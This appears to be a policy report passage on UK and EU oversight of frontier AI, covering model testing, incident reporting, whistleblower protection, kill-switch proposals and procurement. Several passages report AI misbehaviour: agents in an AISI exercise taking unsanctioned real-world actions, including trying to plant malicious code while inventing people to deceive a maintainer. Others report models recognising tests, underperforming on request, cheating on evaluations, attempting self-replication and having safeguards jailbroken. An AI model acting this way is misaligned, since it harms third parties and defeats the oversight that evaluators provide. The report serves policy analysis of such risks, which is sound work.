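Jones described the problem for Parliament as a "challenge of speed". The Crime and Policing Act took 14 months to pass, and by his count the Online Safety Act took eight years in all. The business committee wants its bill in the next session. If ministers introduced it in June 2027 and it took 14 months to pass, it would become law in August 2028. The regulator would then need time to recruit staff and write rules, and by that point few of the models on sale today will matter.

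For this reason many people would put the details in secondary legislation, which ministers can change much faster. An Act might create the regulator and the main duties and leave the tests, thresholds and reporting deadlines to regulations. The government took a similar approach in the Crime and Policing Act, which lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to deal with AI chatbots that produce potentially illegal content.

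Lord Davies of Gower, a Conservative, called that provision "the mother of all Henry VIII powers". Henry VIII powers let ministers rewrite an Act without a new bill. His objection is constitutional, but there is also a practical problem, because a minister who can tighten the rules in a few weeks can loosen them just as quickly, perhaps after a developer threatens to withdraw its model. Companies would find it hard to plan around such rules, and the public would have little reason to rely on them.

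Parliament could limit the danger by setting different procedures for different kinds of change. The Act itself could fix the duty to prevent harm, the regulator's independence and the power to stop a release, so that only another Act could weaken them. Ministers could update the technical details by regulation after consulting AISI. They could also add an urgent new duty immediately, but it would expire unless both Houses approved it within, say, 28 days.

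## Can governments make developers submit models for testing?

The EU can require frontier developers to test their models and, if necessary, to give officials access to them, while the UK can only ask them to. The UK has still done far more testing, because AISI started in 2023 and developers have usually agreed to take part. The Commission gained the power to evaluate models in August 2026 but has apparently not used it yet.

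### Three ways to get a model tested

Narayan said in an October 2025 written answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that AISI tests models before and after release in voluntary collaboration with their developers. AISI designs its own tests, but the developer decides whether to provide a model, which version, and when.

Article 55 of the AI Act makes the developer responsible for testing. The developer chooses the tests, provided that they reflect the state of the art. Signatories to the Code of Practice must also have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models. A signatory is exempt if the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one, or if it searched properly and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Since few people can do this work, failed searches could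 be quite common.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Californian developer in the earlier example says its model cannot break into a well-defended network. Before requesting access to the model, the office can hold a "structured dialogue" about the company's own tests and safeguards, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. If doubts remain, the Commission can issue a decision specifying what the developer must provide.

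Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, that decision can set a minimum speed for the connection to the model, which can greatly affect how long testing takes. Suppose the AI Office gives the model ten attempts at attacking a simulated network and allows 100 million tokens for each. Those billion tokens would take more than eleven days at 1,000 tokens a second and a little over one day at 10,000.

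| | Voluntary access (AISI) | Developer's duty (Article 55 and the Code) | State evaluation (Article 92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | AISI | The developer, with outside evaluators in some cases | The AI Office or its experts |
| When | Before and after release, if the developer agrees | Before release and during the model's life | Probably after release in most cases |
| Access | Whatever the developer agrees to | Full for the developer's staff, and enough for outside evaluators to do a proper test | Whatever the decision specifies, including the model's parameters |
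| Who may publish | AISI, which leaves out dangerous details | The developer, while the AI Office gets the full report | The Commission, subject to business secrecy |
| If the developer refuses | No penalty | Possible fine | Possible fine |

An Article 92 evaluation will usually come late because it tends to follow a complaint, an alert or an unsatisfactory answer. This makes it better suited to checking a developer's claims than to deciding whether a model should go on sale.

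### AISI's staff, money and results

AISI had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding in May 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and its American equivalent's at $10 million. The British government announced another £120 million in October, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would fund almost two years of work at £66 million a year.

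AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the broadest account of its results and is based on research on more than 30 systems. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. On simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI had seen no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously.

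In one study, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set compared with those who used only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. Writing feasible instructions is easier than carrying them out.

AISI also found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, though some safeguards had become much stronger. For certain kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to bypass safeguards differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

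These figures cover models released up to October 2025, so they are already out of date. In 2026 AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling every few months, whereas the trends report had estimated every eight months. It also found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI can download and test such models without their developers' permission, so it can learn something about Chinese companies that have no agreement with it.

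### Two evaluations from 2026

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". To take over the network, an attacker must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of the attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

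Mythos Preview failed on another simulation, built around industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the result reveals little about its ability to attack industrial machinery. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-defended network, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

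The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, and published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Companies deciding how urgently to repair their systems therefore had evidence from a source other than Anthropic. Later models are more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said in September that GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

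AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led more directly to a change by the developer. As well as testing the model's hacking ability, AISI tried to defeat its safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a "universal jailbreak", a method that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked and had no power to require a successful retest before release.

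### When Washington asks for the model first

In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, leaving the institute out of a pre-release evaluation for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States. Before September, the obvious risk to AISI's access was that a developer might lose interest.

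Later that month the American government seems to have intervened directly. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or it was applied unevenly.

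A US executive order from June asks developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government review 30 days before release, according to KEYT. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the order gives the US government an exclusive preview before any other "trusted partner". If American testers used the full 30 days, AISI would have to test after release or ask the company to wait.

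Access had resumed by October, when Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how secure this access was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). Narayan told an MP in January that ministers would not give a running commentary on which models AISI tests (Parallel Parliament), so outsiders may not notice if access lapses again.

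A British mandate would help against an informal American request, since a company could tell the White House that it had to comply in order to sell in Britain. The company might also respond to a mandate by launching later in Britain. A mandate would do little against a binding American ban, such as the temporary export restrictions that stopped foreigners from using two Anthropic models in June.

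### What a mandate would need

A law that only required developers to "submit models for testing" would leave most of the difficult questions open, including what access evaluators should get. If a company gave evaluators the product it sells to the public, they would mainly learn how well its filters work. AISI tests models with developers' cyber filters switched off to measure what the underlying models can do. Evaluators may also need a model's written reasoning to find out why it did something, and for some tests they need its parameters. The Code addresses part of this by calling for signatories to give independent evaluators access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

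The evaluator also needs to keep its questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to answer them correctly. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes work involving Google DeepMind on a method that hides an evaluator's prompts from the company. The collaborators published the method but no score for the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. An earlier demonstration by OpenMined, with Anthropic and AISI, used GPT-2, a small, old model, in place of a frontier model, and five rows of a public dataset in place of a confidential biosecurity test. The approach is promising, but these demonstrations do not show that it can handle a long cyber evaluation.

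Evaluators also need enough time. MindStudio, a software vendor, says that the outside evaluator Apollo Research had roughly three days with GPT-6 Astra. That is enough to run prepared tests but hardly enough to investigate a surprising result and repeat the experiment. Under the EU's Code, officials may have no time to check the Model Report before release. A mandate could set a minimum period, though every extra week would cost the developer sales and delay users' access.

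Secure facilities matter because evaluations can cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber exercise in July in which seven models made 122 runs on two simulated networks. The models had internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

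Narayan told The Indian Express that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly". AISI did end the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the activity had begun on 25 July, and nobody was monitoring the agents as they worked. AISI has since promised live monitoring and tighter internet controls. It also blamed misconfigured instructions, which in some runs led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. A new evaluation unit with less experience than AISI will probably make similar mistakes, so any mandate should set security standards for testers as well as developers.

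Staff may be the tightest constraint. If a law covered ten developers and each released four major models a year, that would mean 40 evaluations annually. AISI studied a little over 30 systems in its first two years. The AI Office's small evaluation unit would face the same problem. The implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a standing list of outside experts, but they must have proper security arrangements and agree to keep what they learn confidential. Universities that depend on publishing research may find those terms unattractive.

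Finally, somebody has to decide what follows a bad result. Two results that both look bad may call for different responses:

- If testers defeat a model's safeguards in six hours, the developer can repair them and the testers can try again.
- If a model can take over a company network, the ability may be inseparable from skills that help people defend networks. Restricting access to vetted users might be more sensible than a ban.

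AISI can only report such findings and discuss them with the company. In the EU, the Commission can restrict the model if the company does not withhold it. A British law would need to grant a similar power and set a standard for using it. Otherwise the government could know that a model was dangerous and still have no legal means of delaying its release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

While governments considered these questions, the companies began making their own arrangements. In September, Anthropic promised an outside institute "wide-ranging access" while it was being criticised for withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). In October, it gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent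 evaluators* compares them to resident bank examiners. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

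Embedded evaluators can discover things that government evaluators with access only to a finished model would miss. In November, for example, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

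The arrangement gives governments less control than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. Bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank cannot choose them or send them away. METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued consent, and a European government cannot tell METR what to investigate. The Commission could partly make up for this by demanding the unredacted reports under Article 91, at least where they concern a model on the EU market. It would then benefit from the evaluators' access without placing its own staff in San Francisco, although companies might become more cautious about what they showed the evaluators.

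### What tests cannot show

One clear success in an evaluation is enough to prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but proving that it lacks the ability is much harder. Suppose each attempt by a model to take over a certain network has an independent 3% chance of success. If testers made ten attempts, there would be about a 74% chance (0.97^10) that all of them failed. A criminal who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

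A test's result also depends on the testers' computing budget. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. In July AISI warned that lower-budget tests could lead policymakers to underestimate models, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Better scaffolding can also raise a model's performance after release. A low score therefore means that the testers did not find the ability with their tools and budget.

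Cheating, by contrast, can inflate scores. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the answer online instead of breaking into the simulated network, automatic scoring may count this as a success even though the model never used the skill being tested. Testers can catch some cheating by reading the records of what the model did, but this takes more staff time, which is already scarce.

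Another problem with testing a model's behaviour is that the model may recognise the test. In April 2026 AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in an isolated test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still named AISI and identified one of its human operators. A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than it would elsewhere. It could also deliberately score badly. AISI's trends report found that models could sometimes do this when told to, although there was no evidence at the time that they did it spontaneously.

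A model that recognises a test can also behave worse, if it believes its actions have no real consequences. AISI still does not know how far the Mythos 5 agent in its July incident thought the people it deceived were fictional. Either way, good conduct in a test is weak evidence about conduct elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

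Even a perfect test before release would come too late for some risks, because a developer may use a model for months to write code and run experiments before offering it to customers. After its own incident in July, AISI warned that capable agents could cause harm in internal research settings by acting beyond their authorised scope. AISI has begun stress-testing the systems developers use to monitor their agents, but only where companies cooperate. As discussed earlier, it is unclear whether the AI Act applies to models that never reach the market.

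Supporters of mandatory testing generally accept that tests are imperfect, but see this as a reason to give evaluators more access. Many of the difficulties are worse when the developer controls the conditions. A legal right to more time, more computing power and repeated tests would make evaluators less likely to miss an ability, and access to internal records would help them check whether a model behaves differently outside tests. Parliament could also require an evaluation before a company uses a powerful model internally. The business committee's proposed controls on training and internal use would be a step towards this.

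They also argue that companies should not judge their own models. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". But he gave AISI no compulsory powers, and the present government has not added any. Narayan defended the voluntary system in August without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

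Imperfect tests can justify compulsory access, as its supporters argue. AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was useful even though nobody could have certified the model as safe. The limits of testing are a much better argument against treating a pass as a licence, because officials would then be vouching for something they could not reliably measure. A mandate could avoid this by requiring access and publication of the main findings, while leaving the developer responsible for whatever the tests missed.

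## Who must report incidents, and who can order a system stopped?

A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice has between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident involving one of its systemic-risk models. No British law requires a developer to report an incident simply because it built the model. The EU can also take models off the market, while British ministers rejected a shutdown power in September 2026.

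### The EU's deadlines

The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, but Article 55 sets no fixed deadline for reporting one. The Code's safety chapter adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a deadline for each type of harm:

| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
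| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers the basic facts, such as who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the company has done about it. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. Meta has not signed the Code, so it has no fixed deadlines.

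The two-day deadline applies only when a disruption is both serious and irreversible. If a cyberattack shuts down a hospital's network for a week and the hospital then recovers everything, the disruption was arguably not irreversible, so the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches would probably apply instead.

Each deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. It may never learn this if, for example, a criminal used the model to attack a water company. The Code therefore expects companies to check sources such as police and media reports, and to make it easy for customers to report problems. Open-weight developers will probably miss the most incidents, because they cannot see how people use downloaded copies.

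### In Britain, the victim reports

Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a hospital or energy company would have to notify its regulator of a significant incident within 24 hours and give a full account within 72 hours. An AI developer would have to report under the Bill only if it covered the developer's own business, for example as a managed service provider. Data protection law adds a separate duty to report breaches of personal data.

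Suppose a fault in an American company's model disables hospital systems in Lyon and Leeds, seriously harming patients. If the developer has signed the Code, it must report the harm in Lyon to the AI Office. In Leeds, the hospital must report, although it may not know why the model failed, and the developer does not have to share its own analysis. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar criticism in October, telling ITPro that even the reporting rules then under consideration might apply only to the "victims".

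MPs had tried to get these reports to include more information about AI. In February Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, proposed that organisations say whether an incident involved a kind of AI failure new to their sector (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). An amendment debated in June would have required technical details of incidents involving AI to be sent to AISI within 72 hours (UK Parliament). Neither proposal appears to have become part of the Bill. The later clause on AI agents would let ministers gather information about an incident, but someone would first have to tell them it had happened.

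### The argument over near misses

In AISI's July exercise, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Such an event falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Under the Code, providers are expected to supply data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident that the near misses may help to explain.

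Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, proposed that Britain go further and require regulated organisations to report near misses within 72 hours. Her clause, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), defined a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or a service but did not. To encourage honesty, it provided that a report would not by itself create new liability for whoever made it.

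The argument for requiring companies to report near misses is familiar from aviation, where they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. An AI agent that tries and fails to steal a password today may succeed once it runs on a better model. Companies also have little reason to voluntarily report an embarrassing incident that nobody outside noticed.

The main objection is the volume of reports. Harding's clause also covered "cyber threats", defined as any potential event that could harm a network or its users, which might include every phishing email. If 1,000 organisations each recorded 20 threats a day, their regulators would receive 20,000 reports daily. Baroness Neville-Jones, also a Conservative, instead wanted to narrow the Bill's definition of an "incident" from an event capable of having an adverse effect to one likely to have it.

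Harding's clause does not seem to have survived, since in November, according to Miller, companies could still choose whether to report an agent's failed attempt. A narrower duty would probably be more useful. It could cover only cases where a safeguard outside the model stopped an agent's attempt to exceed its authority, and it could apply to developers as well as their customers. Developers see attempts across many customers, so they are more likely to notice a pattern.

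### What protection do staff have?

Some incidents inside a developer will become known only if an employee reports them. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the AI Office's channel for people with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors. They can write in any EU language through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The AI Office's general complaints tool requires identification and does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose AI providers, so members of the public have no equivalent way to report a suspected breach.

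Anonymity offers little protection if only a few people knew about the problem. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, therefore also prohibits retaliation. It protects workers, contractors and former staff who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. An employer that dismisses a whistleblower has to prove that it had another reason. Staff who go to the press are also protected in some circumstances, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

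Most people who know about a frontier model's problems work in California. They can use the AI Office's inbox, but a European directive is unlikely to help them much in a dispute with an American employer. The Code partly addresses this by treating a policy of not retaliating against staff who contact the authorities as a sign of a healthy risk culture. The AI Office can ask signatories about such policies, but the Code does not give staff in California a claim in court.

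In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose information that they reasonably believe tends to show one of several listed kinds of wrongdoing, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. They must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. The Act makes it unfair to dismiss an employee for such a disclosure, and a confidentiality agreement cannot prevent a worker from making one.

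AI staff have a gap in whistleblower protection because the UK has no frontier AI law. An engineer at Google DeepMind in London who thinks a safety test was inadequate cannot point to a legal duty to test properly, and would have to argue that the model endangers people. Staff who disclose to an official body also get protection more easily if that body is on a statutory list. The list includes the data protection and financial regulators but apparently not AISI, which would understand the problem best. Ministers could add AISI through secondary legislation, which would be an easy improvement.

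### The power to stop a system

The EU can already restrict, withdraw or recall a model, using the procedure described earlier. In Britain, Alex Sobel proposed a "kill switch" in the Commons, supported by 11 other MPs from several parties. His clause appears in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). The Commons did not add it to the Bill, and Lord Clement-Jones tabled a revised version in the Lords.

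| | EU AI Act | Sobel's clause | Clement-Jones's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A breach of the provider's duties, or serious concern about systemic risk after an evaluation | AI has contributed to a compromise of important networks that poses a "catastrophic risk" | The same as Sobel's |
| Target | The model's provider | Data centres, and AI systems that they make available to many people in the UK or to essential services | Data centres, and any AI system made available to those users |
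| Duties on data centres | None | Install shutdown equipment and a secure line to ministers, hold exercises, and complete a review before restarting | The same, with matching duties for AI providers |
| Notice | Normally ten working days to respond | A report to Parliament within seven days of the order | The same as Sobel's |
| Court challenge | EU General Court | High Court, against enforcement action | The same as Sobel's |
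| Penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | An offence, with no penalty specified | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both |

Both British clauses defined catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have needed only reasonable grounds to believe such an emergency existed.

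The safeguards for companies were weaker than some of the coverage suggested. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. The text required the government to give notice only of action it had already taken, as soon as was reasonably practicable. That notice and the special right to go to the High Court applied when officials used enforcement powers, such as closing premises, and not to the original shutdown order. A company could still have sought ordinary judicial review of the order. In the Lords version, the sponsors had also inserted a subsection without correcting the cross-references after it.

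Sobel's clause seems unlikely to have helped if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil, although Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, which backed the clause, told followers on X that it would. Ministers could not have acted against a secret training run, because they had to wait until AI had contributed to a compromise of a network, and Sobel's version covered only systems already available to essential services or large numbers of people.

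Clement-Jones proposed a separate clause that would have done more to prevent emergencies. It would have let AISI set standards for frontier systems whose capabilities posed a material risk to essential networks, inspect those systems and suspend any that failed. AISI could have acted before an attack, but it would have become the kind of regulator that the Tony Blair Institute and the business committee don't want it to be.

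### Why ministers refused

The Cabinet Office said Britain cannot "simply turn AI off". Its argument, summarised in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), was that blocking a model in Britain does little if it remains available elsewhere.

The sponsors had not claimed that a British switch would work worldwide. Clement-Jones called it a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it damaged critical infrastructure, and said ministers would use it only as a last resort (TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). Miotti argued that a country that cannot shut down AI systems on its own soil is not truly sovereign over AI. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, agreed that ministers needed the power but said Britain also had to depend less on foreign technology (ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves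 half the problem' with national security*).

The government's objection is a strong argument against expecting a national ban to stop a model from existing, but a weaker one against an emergency power, which can be worth having even if it works only on machines in Britain. The damage a shutdown could do to everyone else who relies on those machines would have been a better reason for caution.

### Could ministers use the Civil Contingencies Act?

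Ministers already have a broad emergency power under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. An emergency includes an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting health services, energy, communications or the supply of money. If an emergency has begun or is about to begin, ministers can make regulations that prohibit activities, take over property or create minor offences. The need must be urgent, existing law must be inadequate or too slow, and the measures must be proportionate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones.

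An AI agent that was shutting down the electricity grid would easily qualify, and the regulations could require a data centre to disconnect it. A model that had only escaped its developer's control would be a harder case until serious damage looked imminent.

The Act's main weakness is that it would let ministers order a system stopped but does not require anyone to prepare beforehand by installing the necessary equipment, setting up a secure line or rehearsing. Officials would have to draft regulations during the attack, possibly without a working phone network. Ministers also have little experience of the power, which they did not use even during the Covid pandemic. The strongest argument for the kill switch clauses was therefore that they placed duties on data centres before an emergency.

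### A model in a British data centre

A stop order works best when the model runs in Britain. If an agent running in a data centre near London attacks the grid, the operator can cut the servers' power or network connection, perhaps within minutes. This may not end the attack, since cloud services often move work to another site when one fails, and the agent may already have stolen passwords or copied itself elsewhere. Ministers would need to order the AI company to stop the model at every site, which is why the Lords version added duties for AI providers.

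Closing a whole data centre would be much more destructive, because one building can hold a hospital's records and a bank's payment system and serve hundreds of unrelated businesses. Under both clauses, the data centre would have had to finish a review and take steps to prevent a recurrence before reopening, so the hospital and bank might have had to wait for an investigation into somebody else's model. Operators could reduce the damage by preparing to isolate individual customers, and hospitals and banks could reduce it by keeping a backup in another building.

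### A model served from the United States

Most leading models may run entirely outside Britain, leaving no British data centre to close. The Commission can order an American provider to withdraw its model from the EU and fine it for refusing. The wording of Clement-Jones's clause also seems to cover a foreign system with many British users, but ministers would still depend on the company to obey.

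Access to a foreign model can end quickly. In June the American government withdrew foreigners' access to an Anthropic model, and Dame Chi Onwurah cited the decision in the Commons as a warning about dependence. But blocking a country's users does not stop a model from attacking that country. An agent on a server in Virginia could break into a British hospital's computers even if the model had no British customers, and only the company or the American authorities could switch it off.

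A British order could still protect organisations from a model they use themselves. In August the government tabled "vendor-related directions" in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). These would let ministers tell specified providers of essential services to stop using a supplier's product if it created a risk to national security, even if the supplier was abroad. Ministers would first have to conclude that the order was necessary and proportionate. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the government's reason for refusing the kill switch, because it is based on the assumption that stopping the use of a product in Britain can be worthwhile even if its use continues elsewhere.

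The disruption caused by an order to stop a model would depend on what the model was doing. If a hospital used it to draft 1,000 discharge letters a day and saved staff ten minutes on each, stopping it would add about 167 hours of work a day, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. The hospital could probably manage that for a while by delaying less urgent work. A bank that relied on the model to screen payments for fraud might have to either delay payments or let more fraud through. Both organisations would need time to test another company's model before switching to it.

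Edwin Weijdema of Veeam, which makes data backup software, told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a business more than a fine. Regulators could soften the effect by letting critical users continue under supervision, as long as those uses were not the dangerous ones.

### An open-weight model that people have already downloaded

A stop order is weakest once a developer has published a model's files. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model, and platforms such as Hugging Face could remove it, but existing copies would remain and people could keep sharing them privately. Neither British clause clearly covered a developer that had published a model but did not run it for anyone.

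Governments could still order cloud companies to stop hosting the model. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, so such an order would hinder attackers who rent computing power, at least until they found a foreign supplier. It would not affect groups that have their own servers.

The users most likely to obey an order to stop would be the least dangerous ones. A hospital might run an open-weight model on its own computers to avoid sending patients' records to an American company. An order would take that tool away from the hospital, while a criminal gang would keep its copy. If the problem is what attackers can do with the model, the government would do better to let the hospital keep using it and help the hospital repair the weaknesses the model can exploit. An order makes more sense if the model itself is unsafe to use, for example because someone has hidden a flaw in it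 that leaks data.

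## What can public purchasing achieve?

A government that has no power to make developers report incidents can still refuse to buy from those that don't report them. In the earlier example, where a faulty American model harmed patients in Leeds, the developer did not have to share its analysis with the hospital. A contract could have required it to do so without a new Act of Parliament. But such a term protects only the buyers who obtain it, and public bodies account for a small share of frontier developers' sales.

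### Four chances to set a condition

Suppose an NHS trust wants an AI assistant to draft discharge letters and book follow-up appointments. It can influence the supplier in four ways:

| Method | What the trust might do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum conditions | Accept only bidders whose model independent evaluators have tested | The condition must be proportionate to what the contract needs |
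| Award criteria | Give more marks for safeguards that stop the assistant exceeding its authority | The criteria must relate to what the trust is buying |
| Contract terms | Require notice of incidents within 24 hours, access for auditors and help with moving to another supplier | The supplier has to agree, and the trust has to enforce the terms |
| Exclusion | Reject a bidder that seriously breached an earlier public contract | Only the grounds listed in law count |

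Contract terms are especially important for frontier AI because the product can change after the sale. If a public buyer tests a hosted model in January, the developer may have replaced it by March. A useful clause would require the developer to give notice of the change, keep the old version available for a few months and let the buyer leave without penalty if the new version failed the buyer's tests.

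Many public bodies buy frontier AI through a cloud provider or a software company and have no contract with the developer. A hospital trust that buys this way can bind only its supplier, so it would have to require the supplier to obtain matching promises from the developer. A small software firm has little chance of persuading OpenAI to admit the hospital's auditors.

### What British buyers may ask for

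The Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, governs most larger public contracts in the UK. Minimum conditions must be a proportionate way of checking that a supplier can perform the contract, and award criteria must relate to the contract's subject matter. The trust could therefore ask how the developer tested the model behind the assistant, but it would probably not be able to mark a bidder down for training a more dangerous model that the trust was not buying.

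This rule stops buyers from using contracts to pursue unrelated causes, but it also largely prevents them from setting requirements for a developer's internal research. A buyer can demand good evidence about one model and still learn nothing about the developer's next one.

The Act also lets public bodies exclude a supplier that threatens national security. A council or hospital trust needs a minister's agreement before it rejects a bidder on this ground. Ministers can also investigate a supplier and put it on a public debarment list. If the supplier threatens national security, they can make its exclusion compulsory for specified kinds of contract. These powers would apply to a developer controlled by a hostile state. Careless safety testing is less clearly a threat to national security, although a developer that repeatedly let its agents break into other people's systems might qualify.

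Poor performance on an earlier public contract is a separate ground for exclusion. It is probably more useful against an ordinary commercial developer, because the buyer only has to prove what happened under that contract.

### The EU's rules and their replacement

Directive 2014/24 requires EU public buyers to link award criteria and contract conditions to the subject matter of the contract. The criteria and conditions can cover how a supplier produces what it sells, so a city could assess how a developer trained and tested the model on offer. The directive's preamble rules out criteria about a company's general corporate policy. A developer's safety framework falls between the two, because it is a company-wide policy that also determines how each model is tested. A careful buyer would ask for evidence that the developer had applied the framework to the model on offer.

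Public authorities spend more than €2.6 trillion a year, of which €600 billion is subject to EU procurement rules, according to EU Reporter's *Commission seeks views on the revision of the public procurement directives* (2025).

On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the EU's three main procurement directives with a single regulation, the Public Procurement Act, according to Jones Day's *Commission proposes EU Public Procurement Act*. Several changes would help a buyer that cared about AI safety. Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* explains that quality would normally have to count for at least 30% of a bid's score. Throughout a purchase, buyers would have to consider security and public safety, including cybersecurity and harmful dependence on a supplier. They would also get specific rules for ending a contract on security grounds.

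A less prominent change, allowing buyers to modify a contract by up to 15% of its initial value without a new competition, could matter as much. A ministry with a €10 million contract could then add up to €1.5 million of testing if its supplier's model turned out to be more capable than expected.

None of this would help before about the end of 2029, even if the negotiations finished on time. ANCE (2026), the Italian construction industry's association, reports that the negotiators aim to finish in late 2027. The regulation would apply two years after it entered into force, and buyers would use the 2014 rules until then.

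### Model clauses for AI

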